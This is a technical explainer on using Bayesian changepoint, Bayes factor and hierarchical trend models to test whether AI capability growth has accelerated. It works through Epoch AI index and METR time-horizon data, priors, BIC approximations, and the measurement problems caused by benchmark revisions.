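# Bayesian changepoint and hierarchical trend models for AI capability data

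## The question and the statistical ideas it needs

A changepoint model describes a series whose behaviour may change at an unknown date. It has one set of parameters before the date and another after it, and the analyst estimates the date together with the parameters. The Bayesian version gives probabilities for whether a change took place, when it happened, and how large it was. A hierarchical trend model covers several series at once and assumes that their trends are similar but not identical.

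Evaluators run each new AI model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and analysts plot the resulting series of scores against release dates. The question is how probable it is, given these data, that the growth rate of AI capability has risen.

A sustained rise could be an early sign that AI is accelerating its own development. Developers use AI to write code, and if that makes research faster, better models arrive sooner and speed up the research again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. It calls for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes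 the Claude models, warns that fully self-improving AI might raise the risk of humans losing control over it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that depends on a growth rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling is plausibly due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate, published in November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The choice of analysis deserves some care because the low end would hardly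 matter and the high end would matter a great deal. A changepoint model can help only with the threshold's first condition, because it estimates whether a slope changed but not whether the cause was AI, more computing power or a new training method.

There is little data for detecting a break because analysts usually keep only frontier points, meaning models whose score beat every earlier model's score at release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes this as the default in earlier work by METR and by Epoch itself, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI's analysis of its own capabilities index has only 17 such points. If the break is recent, perhaps three or four of them lie after it, and a line through so few points can be steep by chance.

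The scores are also noisy. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the models on its frontier, is about five points wide, equal to several months of progress. The tests keep changing too. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too high for further progress to show. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A long trend therefore has to combine several tests.

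*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a simulation in which the growth rate doubled, and a fit with a single break detected the change about three months after it began. Changes in real series may be less clear.

### Trends and changepoints

The simplest trend is a straight line:

score = a + b × t + noise

Here t is time in years, a is the starting level, and b is the slope, or growth rate. The noise is the scatter of individual scores around the line. The slope is in points per year for an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It is in doublings per year for a quantity that grows exponentially, such as the length of task a model can complete.

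A changepoint, or break, is a date at which the slope changes from b to b + δ. If an index rises 8 points a year before the break and 12 after it, δ is 4. Acceleration means δ is positive. The analyst does not know whether there was a break, when it occurred, or how large δ is.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics describes each of these unknowns with a probability distribution. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary. The prior is the distribution before the analyst sees the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior, which is the distribution after seeing the data.

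Suppose an analyst's prior for the change in slope is centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points per year. The estimate from the scores alone is a rise of 6, with a standard error of 4. The prior and the data are equally precise, so the posterior is centred halfway between them, on a rise of 3, and the probability that the slope rose at all is about 86% (own calculation). The prior affects the result most when the series is short and noisy. If the standard error were 1 instead of 4, the posterior would be centred close to 6 and the prior would have little effect.

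Engineers already report this kind of result. *Bayesian Changepoint Detection for Smart Sensing of Battery Degradation* (2026) fits a break to the wear of 14 battery cells. The typical break falls between 380 and 420 charging cycles, with a 95% interval 50 to 80 cycles wide. For every cell, the probability that the slope is steeper after the break exceeds 90%. A battery cell can go through hundreds of cycles, so these fits can use far more data than a fit to 17 frontier models.

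The battery model and the invented example both assume that the slope changed and leave open only the size and direction of the change. In the invented example, the probability of a rise was 50% before any data came in. Someone who thinks the old trend probably continued needs a model that gives "no change" its own probability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) identifies this step as a key development in the tests of Harold Jeffreys, who gave the hypothesis of exactly no effect a definite prior probability and compared it with an alternative that allowed a range of effects.

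### Marginal likelihood and the Bayes factor

To compare two such hypotheses, the analyst needs the probability of the data under each. This is simple to calculate for "no change", because δ is zero. Under "change", the probability depends on the unknown value of δ, so the analyst averages the likelihood over the possible values, weighted by the prior. This average is called the marginal likelihood, and the ratio of the two hypotheses' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor.

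The averaging penalizes vague hypotheses. A hypothesis that allows slope changes of every size spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it gives little to the one that occurred. In the invented example, the Bayes factor for change over no change is only 1.2 (own calculation), so the scores are barely evidence that a change took place, even though they gave an 86% probability of a rise once the analyst assumed a change.

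The Bayes factor feeds into one short formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 that growth has sped up, which is a probability of 20%. The observed scores are 6 times as probable if growth has sped up as if it has not. The posterior odds are then 1/4 × 6 = 1.5, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%.

A Bayes factor between 3 and 20 counts as "positive evidence" on a widely used scale by Kass and Raftery, which Sosa and colleagues reproduce. Whether such evidence makes a speed-up probable depends on its prior probability, the probability assigned to it before seeing the data. A Bayes factor of 6 raises a prior of 50% to 86%, but a prior of 5% to only 24% (own calculation). Raising the 5% prior to 60% would require a factor of 28.5. Jeffreys thought it reasonable to require more evidence for a phenomenon with unfavourable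 prior odds.

### When the date of the break is unknown

The analyst does not know in advance when the break happened, if there was one, so a Bayesian analysis averages over the date as well. Suppose there are three possible dates, equally probable beforehand, and the scores are 2, 4 and 12 times as probable with a break at the first, second and third dates, respectively, as with no break. The average of these ratios is 6, the Bayes factor from the calculation above. The posterior also gives a probability for each date. If there was a break, the probability that it happened at the third date is 12/18, or two in three.

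An analyst who picked the best date and reported the evidence for that date alone would have used 12 instead of 6 and got 75% instead of 60% (own calculation). The extra 15 percentage points come only from the search. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *A Review of Changepoint Detection Models*, describe a common non-Bayesian method that searches this way. It finds the date and size of change that fit best and detects a changepoint if the fit exceeds a threshold, which has to be high enough to allow for the search. The Bayesian method in their review sums over the possible times since the last break. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) uses a set-up close to the one needed here, with two linear regimes, an unknown changepoint and equal prior weight on every candidate date.

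### How this differs from a significance test

In a significance test, the analyst assumes that nothing changed and calculates how often chance alone would produce an apparent change at least as large as the one in the data. That frequency is the p-value, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. *A Bayesian Discrete Framework for Enhancing Decision-Making Processes in Clinical Trial Designs* (2026) explains that a p-value does not directly measure the support for competing hypotheses. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean a 97% probability that growth has sped up. Calculating that probability would require an initial probability of a speed-up, which the test does not include.

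The two methods can reach opposite conclusions. Sosa and colleagues consider a city with 98,451 births, of which 49,581 were boys, and ask whether boys and girls are equally likely. The p-value is 0.023, so the test rejects equal chances. The Bayesian calculation gives equal chances and the alternative the same prior probability, and the alternative treats every proportion of boys from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The resulting probability that the chances are equal is 95%. Nearly all of the alternative's prior weight lies on proportions far from the observed 50.4%, which lowers its marginal likelihood.

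That is a good argument against reading p-values as probabilities, but it also shows how much the result depends on the prior. Nobody seriously expects 10% or 90% of births to be boys. With the same data, restricting the alternative to proportions between 49% and 51% increases its marginal likelihood fiftyfold and lowers the probability of equal chances from 95% to 28% (own calculation).

A Bayes factor does not depend on the prior odds, but it does depend on the prior on the size of the effect. *A Bayesian Discrete Framework* therefore goes too far in calling it an objective measure of the evidence from the data alone. *A tutorial on generalizing the default Bayesian t-test via posterior sampling* (2018) is more careful, noting that the analyst must specify priors on all the parameters and that any given Bayes factor reflects that choice. More data may not remove the problem. Sosa and colleagues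 point out that Bayesian and classical estimates tend to converge in large samples, but that hypothesis tests generally do not. The sensible response is to state the priors and repeat the calculation with others.

*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) recommends an upper limit on the Bayes factor that depends only on the p-value, for readers who distrust every prior on effect size. The usual formula is 1 / (−e × p × ln p), where e is about 2.718. At p = 0.05 the limit is about 2.5, so a result that just reaches significance could raise an analyst's probability that the effect is real from 20% to at most 38% (own calculation).

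### Several benchmarks at once

Capability data usually come from more than one benchmark, and each may have its own slope change. A hierarchical model estimates a separate slope change for each benchmark but assumes that these changes come from a shared distribution, whose mean and spread it estimates from the same data. This is a compromise between fitting every benchmark separately, which ignores what they have in common, and treating them all as one, which ignores real differences. Sosa and colleagues call the effect partial pooling, which balances the information from each unit (here, a benchmark) against the information from the group. The other benchmarks therefore strongly affect the estimate for a benchmark with four noisy points but barely change the estimate for one with forty precise points.

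### The order of the work

The analyst first prepares the series by deciding which AI models count, choosing a scale on which steady progress is a straight line, and recording how uncertain each score is. The next step is to build a changepoint model for a single series and set priors on how often breaks occur and how large they are. The analyst can then update the probability of acceleration whenever a developer releases a new model. Li and colleagues call this online detection, and note that offline detection is slower but more accurate. Eventually one model will score far above the trend, and the analyst has to judge whether it marks a new slope or is just an unusually good model. After that, the analyst adds other benchmarks using a hierarchical model. An analyst who has the results on individual tasks can also estimate the models' abilities, the difficulty of the tasks and the trend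 together. Finally, the analyst tests the method on simulated series, with and without a break, and reports the probability of acceleration next to the priors that produced it.

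## Preparing the capability series

Suppose the best AI models gain the same amount of ability every year, and an analyst tracks them on a single benchmark. Their scores might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% (own calculation). The yearly gain rises from 7 percentage points to 23, then falls back to 7. Fitting a changepoint model to these percentages would indicate a speed-up and then a slowdown, even though ability grew steadily.

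The bend comes from the test's floor and ceiling. A saturated benchmark cannot rank the best models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a very hard benchmark cannot rank the worst ones, because a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. The analyst therefore has to change the scale before fitting any trend.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Item response theory (IRT) is the usual tool. Its two-parameter version gives each test-taker an ability θ, and gives each question a difficulty d and a discrimination a:

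P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − d)))

A test-taker whose ability θ equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. With a = 1, one more unit of ability raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance to only 98% (own calculation). Both gains are the same step in θ, so steady progress gives a straight line on the ability scale.

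Epoch AI fits this model to individual questions to build an index of mathematical ability. Some test scores first need a correction for guessing. The analyst subtracts the guessing rate from the raw score and divides by the difference between 100% and the guessing rate, so a raw score of 40% on a four-option test becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 20%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same curve, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the original version, which used the 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks left after excluding models with three or fewer scores. A least-squares fit finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both. Epoch AI has since expanded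 the index to 41 benchmarks.

The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper therefore fixes one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The published index (ECI) instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points, so the paper's frontier growth rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year (own calculation).

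A single ability number hides differences in how well a model does on different kinds of task. The paper's fit underpredicts Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a coding benchmark and overpredicts several Claude models' scores on a test that uses images. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version. The slope of the general index depends on its mix of benchmarks, and faster progress in mathematics alone could raise that slope.

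### Time horizons and their logarithm

METR's time horizon measures difficulty in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR gives the formula as:

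P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or h/4 when β is 1. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight. METR computes its intervals by resampling families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve.

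Analysts take the logarithm of the time horizon h before fitting a trend. A horizon that doubles every six months curves upward when plotted in hours, but its base-2 logarithm follows a straight line with a slope of 2 doublings per year. On this scale, a move from 4 to 8 minutes is the same size as one from 4 to 8 hours.

Equal steps in log time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted data on 228 METR tasks, using the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans. In that fit, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to linear in log time elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By METR's original estimates, the best models' horizons rose from about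 5 minutes to about 30 between March 2023 and October 2024, within the range where difficulty barely rises. Log horizons therefore overstate the growth in ability over those months, and correcting them would make a later acceleration look larger.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does. This is a serious problem for any claim of acceleration, because showing that gains are getting bigger requires a scale with equal steps. For example, time horizons that grow steadily on a log scale accelerate when measured in hours. A changepoint model can only show a break on a stated scale, but the analyst can try another scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that log time horizons are roughly linear in its ability scores (R² = 0.85), so a large break in one series should also be visible in the other.

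### Which models count

For its analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI took a running maximum of the scores of 149 models, which gave these 17 frontier points:

| Model | Release date | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 Dec 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 |
| GLaM | 13 Dec 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1–116.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 28 Jan 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9–127.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 Mar 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
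| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3–131.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7–129.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.3 | 117.9–130.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.3 | 125.2–134.0 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.4 | 130.8–138.0 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 Apr 2025 | 144.0 | 141.1–146.3 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 |
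| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 148.8 | 146.9–153.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | none (fixes the scale) |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 148.0–152.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |

Taking a running maximum favours lucky scores. GPT-5 Pro is in the table because it beat GPT-5 by 0.33 points, and GPT-5.1 is missing because it fell short of GPT-5 Pro by 0.08, though both margins are much smaller than the intervals. If two equally good models each have a measurement error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the higher score will on average be 0.8 points too high. With five such models, the excess is 1.7 points (own calculation). The frontier can rise by almost a point just because more developers are competing at the top. That would add nearly 2 points a year to the slope of a six-month segment, but it hardly matters over four years.

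The points also depend on one another, because a lucky score raises the score that every later model has to beat. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3, which kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet off the frontier a month later with 130.0. Claude would have been a frontier point if Gemini had scored three points lower. A likelihood that multiplies 17 separate probabilities treats the points as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

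Uneven release cadence also means that the recent period dominates the fit if all points have equal weight. Only three frontier points fall between March 2022 and the end of February 2024, while eleven fall in the 19 months from April 2024.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways to see whether the preparation changed the result. The first keeps only the frontier points. The second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. This reduces the selection for lucky scores, because inclusion usually depends more on a model's name than on its score, although developers may reserve a new version number for a model that did well.

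The third way, the daily maximum, assigns each day the best score achieved so far. Changes in release frequency can distort this series badly. Suppose ability rises steadily by 12 points a year and developers switch from annual to monthly releases. The daily maximum trails the true line by an average of 6 points before the switch and half a point after it, so the series gains an extra 5.5 points even though the pace of progress hasn't changed (own calculation). The fourth way, daily interpolation, avoids this by drawing a straight line between consecutive records.

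However, interpolation adds no evidence. It turns the 17 points in the table into about 1,440 daily values, and a model that treated these as independent would overstate the information about 85-fold (own calculation). The interpolated value for a given day also depends on the next record, which nobody knew yet, so the method is unsuitable for updating a probability as models come out.

An analyst could also use all 149 models. This avoids the running maximum, but many of them are small models that developers never meant to compete at the frontier. A trend fitted to all of them would partly track how many small models were released each year. The statistical model would need an extra term for how far each release falls short of the frontier.

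For a Bayesian fit to one short series, it is reasonable to start with the frontier points and use the named releases as a good check. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data, so the choice of which AI models to include probably does not create the apparent acceleration by itself, though it can change how large the acceleration appears.

### Measurement error

In the table, Gopher's interval is 27 points wide and Gemini 3 Pro's is 7. Early models have few benchmark results, and Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023. Yet both of Epoch's trend analyses used unweighted least squares, which gives a 5-point residual the same weight for Gopher as for Gemini 3 Pro.

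A Bayesian model can give each point its own error:

scoreᵢ = trend(tᵢ) + uᵢ + eᵢ

The term uᵢ is real scatter, because some models are better than the trend and some worse, and its standard deviation τ is the same for every model. The term eᵢ is measurement error, with a standard deviation sᵢ taken from the model's own interval. If both are normal and independent, their variances add, and the log-likelihood is:

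−½ × Σ [ ln(τ² + sᵢ²) + (scoreᵢ − trend(tᵢ))² / (τ² + sᵢ²) ] + constant

Dividing each squared miss by τ² + sᵢ² gives uncertain points less influence. A 90% interval is about 3.3 standard deviations wide, so sᵢ is roughly 8.3 for Gopher and 2.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. If τ is 1.5 points, Gemini 3 Pro gets almost 11 times as much weight as Gopher (own calculation).

This weighting lowers the estimate of early progress. An unweighted line through the six frontier points before April 2024 rises by 9.0 points a year, while the weighted line rises by 7.2, with a standard error of 2.7 (own calculation, with τ again at 1.5). A lower early slope makes a later speed-up look larger, but the analyst also has to acknowledge that the early slope is poorly known.

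The normal approximation is crude here. Gopher's score is 22 points above the bottom of its interval and 5.5 below the top, so its error distribution should be skewed. GPT-5 has no interval only because it fixes the scale, so the analyst should give it an error similar to its neighbours' instead of treating it as exact. Models tested on the same benchmarks also share errors, which the independent terms above leave out. A joint distribution of all the scores would capture both the skew and the shared errors. Epoch AI has moved in this direction. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

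Time horizons are even less precise. A METR researcher puts the usual error at about a factor of 2 in each direction, which implies a standard deviation of about half a doubling if the intervals are 95% intervals. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Under the same assumption, that interval implies a standard deviation of nearly one doubling (own calculation), so the newest point alone provides little evidence about whether the slope has recently changed.

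Errors in the human times can also matter, but an error of the same proportion on every task shifts all horizons by the same factor and doesn't change the growth rate. When ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons' intervals widened by 14% and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length is more serious, because only the newest models succeed on long tasks. METR may have used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

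### When the test changes

Benchmarks change during the period an analyst wants to study. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public record up to August 2026 and treats a score as the result of a model, a benchmark version, a prompting or agent setup, a computing budget and a scoring method. A change in any of the other four can change the score while the model stays the same.

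Changing a benchmark's tasks can change the estimated trend even when the AI models stay the same. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and revised another 53 (METR, 2026). The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. With lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised growth from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year (own calculation).

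To measure such effects, Costa regresses new log horizons on old ones for models with both. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, which would leave the growth rate unchanged. The estimated slope, from seven models, is 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). An analyst who combined old estimates for early models with new estimates for later ones could therefore mistake a 20% stretch of the log scale for faster progress. With seven models, the regression can reliably detect only a stretch of about 25% or more; detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models. Because the regression also ignores error in the old horizons, the slope indicates a possible distortion but is not reliable enough for converting old horizons to new ones.

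Of the audit's 71 substantive measurements, 52 come from METR's programme. Those 52 share tasks and scoring methods, so their errors may be related. Costa's 62 AI systems are a selected sample, but the same problem affects any analysis that counts many METR results as independent confirmations.

METR's suite also ran short of hard tasks. It had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that the suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Near this limit, small changes to the analysis have large effects. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

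In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This looks like acceleration compared with the earlier suite's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, but like a slowdown compared with its 89 days since 2024. To tell whether growth has sped up or slowed, the analyst needs models measured on both suites and growth rates calculated over the same period.

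Each refit of the ECI can also change old scores. When Epoch AI added older models for the analysis behind the 17 points, the largest change in rank was from 97th to 102nd. The switch to a Bayesian model is a bigger revision, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies one weakness. A score of 100% is infinite on a log-odds scale, so an analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower score. Using 99% gives 4.6, while using 99.9% gives 6.9 (own calculation). The strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores, so this choice can change the slope of the recent part of a trend.

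By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had set the record on the index with a score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That is 20 points above the table's score for Gemini 3 Pro from a year earlier, but some of the difference may come from refits and the change of method. To include the newer models, an analyst should take old and new scores from the same version of the index, then select the frontier again.

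## Fitting a changepoint to one series

A line with a break nearly always fits a series better than a straight line because it has more parameters. The analyst must therefore check whether the improvement is larger than the extra parameters alone would explain. The answer also depends on which other trend shapes the analyst compares.

### The rival shapes

In the table below, t is time in years and c is the date of the break. The term max(0, t − c) is zero before the break and equals the number of years since the break afterwards.

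| Shape | Expected score at time t | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b × t | constant |
| Hinge | a + b × t + δ × max(0, t − c) | changes by δ at c |
| Level jump | a + b × t, plus J from date c | the same before and after c |
| Jump with new slope | a + b × t + δ × max(0, t − c), plus J from date c | changes by δ at c |
| Smooth acceleration | for example a + b × t + q × t² | rises all the time |

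These shapes can look alike in four years of data but imply very different forecasts. After a level jump, progress continues at the old pace from a higher starting point. After a hinge, it continues at the new pace. Under smooth acceleration, the pace keeps rising.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI also fitted smooth curves other than the quadratic: a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. Another candidate used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, each with its own level and slope, instead of changing the line at a date. Several of the accelerating shapes fitted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

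*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes a similar choice about air pollution in Houston. Between 1974 and 1986, the rate of very high ozone readings might have stayed the same, fallen gradually or dropped abruptly. Kass and Raftery knew of no classical test for comparing the gradual and abrupt models, since neither is a special case of the other. A Bayes factor depends only on the probability of the data under each model, so it can compare any two of the shapes above.

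### Epoch AI's break analysis

In December 2025 Epoch AI compared the straight line with the hinge on the 17 frontier points, which run from December 2021 to November 2025. The analysts tried 5,000 candidate break dates, leaving out the edges of the series. For each date they fitted the hinge by least squares and recorded the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared differences between the scores and the fitted trend.

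RSS was lowest with the break at 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. An earlier version of the analysis had shifted the second line to meet the first instead of fitting both together. Correcting this moved the break by one day and changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year.

Epoch AI then checked how much the result depended on particular models, using a bootstrap. This means drawing models at random from the data set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others drop out. The analysts picked out the frontier points of each new data set and fitted the hinge to them. The 90% intervals were:

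| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 6 | 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 13 | 18 |
| Later slope divided by earlier slope | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Break date | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

These intervals come from fitting a hinge to every resampled series, so they describe the size and date of a break assuming there was one. Epoch AI separately resampled the 17 frontier points themselves, drawing 17 at a time with replacement. The hinge had a better Bayesian information criterion (BIC) score than the straight line in about 80% of 2,000 such series. This does not mean there is an 80% probability that growth sped up, because each series contains only about 11 different models on average (own calculation), and a flexible curve can fit a few distinct points more easily than many.

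### How BIC approximates a Bayes factor

BIC combines a model's fit with a penalty for its number of parameters, and lower values are better. For normal errors, apart from a constant, it is:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters. The straight line has an RSS of 237 and two parameters. The hinge has an RSS of 138 (both own calculation) and four parameters, because Epoch AI counted the break date as a parameter. The BICs are 50.4 for the line and 47.0 for the hinge. Exponentiating half the difference gives an approximate Bayes factor, which is how Epoch AI got its figure of 5.7 in favour of the hinge.

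An analyst can calculate BIC without choosing a prior, but it still corresponds to one. The CBMS lecture notes *Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity* (2012) explain that BIC leaves out one term of the approximate Bayes factor because it does not grow with n. The omitted term equals exactly 1 under a "unit information" prior, a normal distribution that is centred on the best-fitting value and carries as much information as one average observation. For a slope change in April 2024, this prior would have a standard deviation of about 9.3 points a year (own calculation).

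Centring a prior on the best-fitting value uses the data twice, first to place the prior and then to test it. If the analyst had known in advance that any break must have happened on 8 April 2024, the hinge would have had only three parameters, and BIC would give a Bayes factor of 24. An exact calculation with a prior of the same width centred on zero gives 10 (own calculation). The centring accounts for part of this gap, and most of the rest arises because BIC is an approximation for long series and this one has only 17 points.

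The unknown break date causes a more basic problem. BIC relies on the likelihood having a single, roughly bell-shaped peak in each parameter. But if the slope never changed, every break date fits equally well, and if it did change, the likelihood can have several peaks in different gaps between models. Hannart and Naveau (2012), in *An Improved Bayesian Information Criterion for Multiple Change-Point Models*, point out that BIC is well grounded for regular models but lacks desirable properties for changepoint models. In Epoch AI's calculation, counting the date as a fourth parameter divides the Bayes factor by √17, or about 4.1, whether the plausible dates cover six months or six years.

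Statisticians have proposed several repairs, including the modified BIC, which was designed for series whose mean jumps from one level to another. *tidychangepoint* (2024), which describes a software package for finding breaks, gives the modified BIC's penalty as 3 × ln n for each break, plus the sum of ln(ℓ / n) over the segments, where ℓ is the number of points in a segment. The April 2024 hinge has 6 points before it and 11 after. This penalty lowers the hinge's Bayes factor from 5.7 to 2.9 (own calculation), though the formula was not designed for hinges.

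According to *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024), the modified BIC penalises breaks that are close together less than breaks spread evenly through the series. By the same arithmetic, it penalises a single break just before the last few points less than one in the middle. This is a drawback here because the end of the series is where a short run of unusually good models is most likely to look like acceleration.

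Hannart and Naveau put explicit priors on the spacing and size of the breaks. They work on temperature records, which contain artificial breaks when a weather station moves or changes its instruments. Earlier studies had found such a break every 13 years on average, and in simulations most of the method's improvement over other criteria came from the information about spacing. Nobody has a comparable record of past breaks in AI progress, so priors for capability data have to be based on weaker evidence.

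### Using an explicit prior

The analyst can avoid the approximation by choosing a prior for the slope change δ and calculating the marginal likelihoods directly. Suppose the prior is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Both models have the same flat prior on the starting level and slope, and the same standard prior on the amount of noise. For a single fixed break date, the Bayes factor for a hinge over a straight line is then:

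BF = (1 + g)^((n − 3)/2) / (1 + g × (1 − R²))^((n − 2)/2)

where g = s² × S / σ²

For the April 2024 break, n is 17. R² is the share of the straight line's RSS that the hinge removes, which is (237 − 138) / 237 = 0.42. The variance of the scores around the trend, σ², is about 9.9, so a typical score is about 3 points from the fitted line.

S measures how much a hinge at date c differs from a straight line. To calculate it, the analyst computes max(0, t − c) for each of the 17 models, which is zero for models released before the break and the number of years since the break for later ones. The analyst then fits a straight line to these values against release date, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that line. S depends on the release dates but not on the scores. If S is small, a straight line fits the hinge closely, and the scores carry little information about a change of slope.

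For 8 April 2024, S is 1.94. The standard error of the slope change is σ/√S, or about 2.3 points a year, so the estimated increase of 7.1 points a year is about three standard errors from zero. With s = 7, g is about 9.6 and the Bayes factor is about 11 (own calculation).

Rearranging the formula shows how the marginal likelihood penalises flexibility:

BF = [(1 + g) / (1 + g × (1 − R²))]^((n − 2)/2) / √(1 + g)

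The part before the final division measures the improvement in fit and equals 35 here. The divisor, √(1 + g), is the penalty for spreading the prior over many possible slope changes and equals 3.3. Dividing 35 by 3.3 gives 11. A larger s can raise the first part to 57 at most, but it raises the penalty without limit. An analyst who allowed for enormous slope changes would therefore favour the straight line, even with these data.

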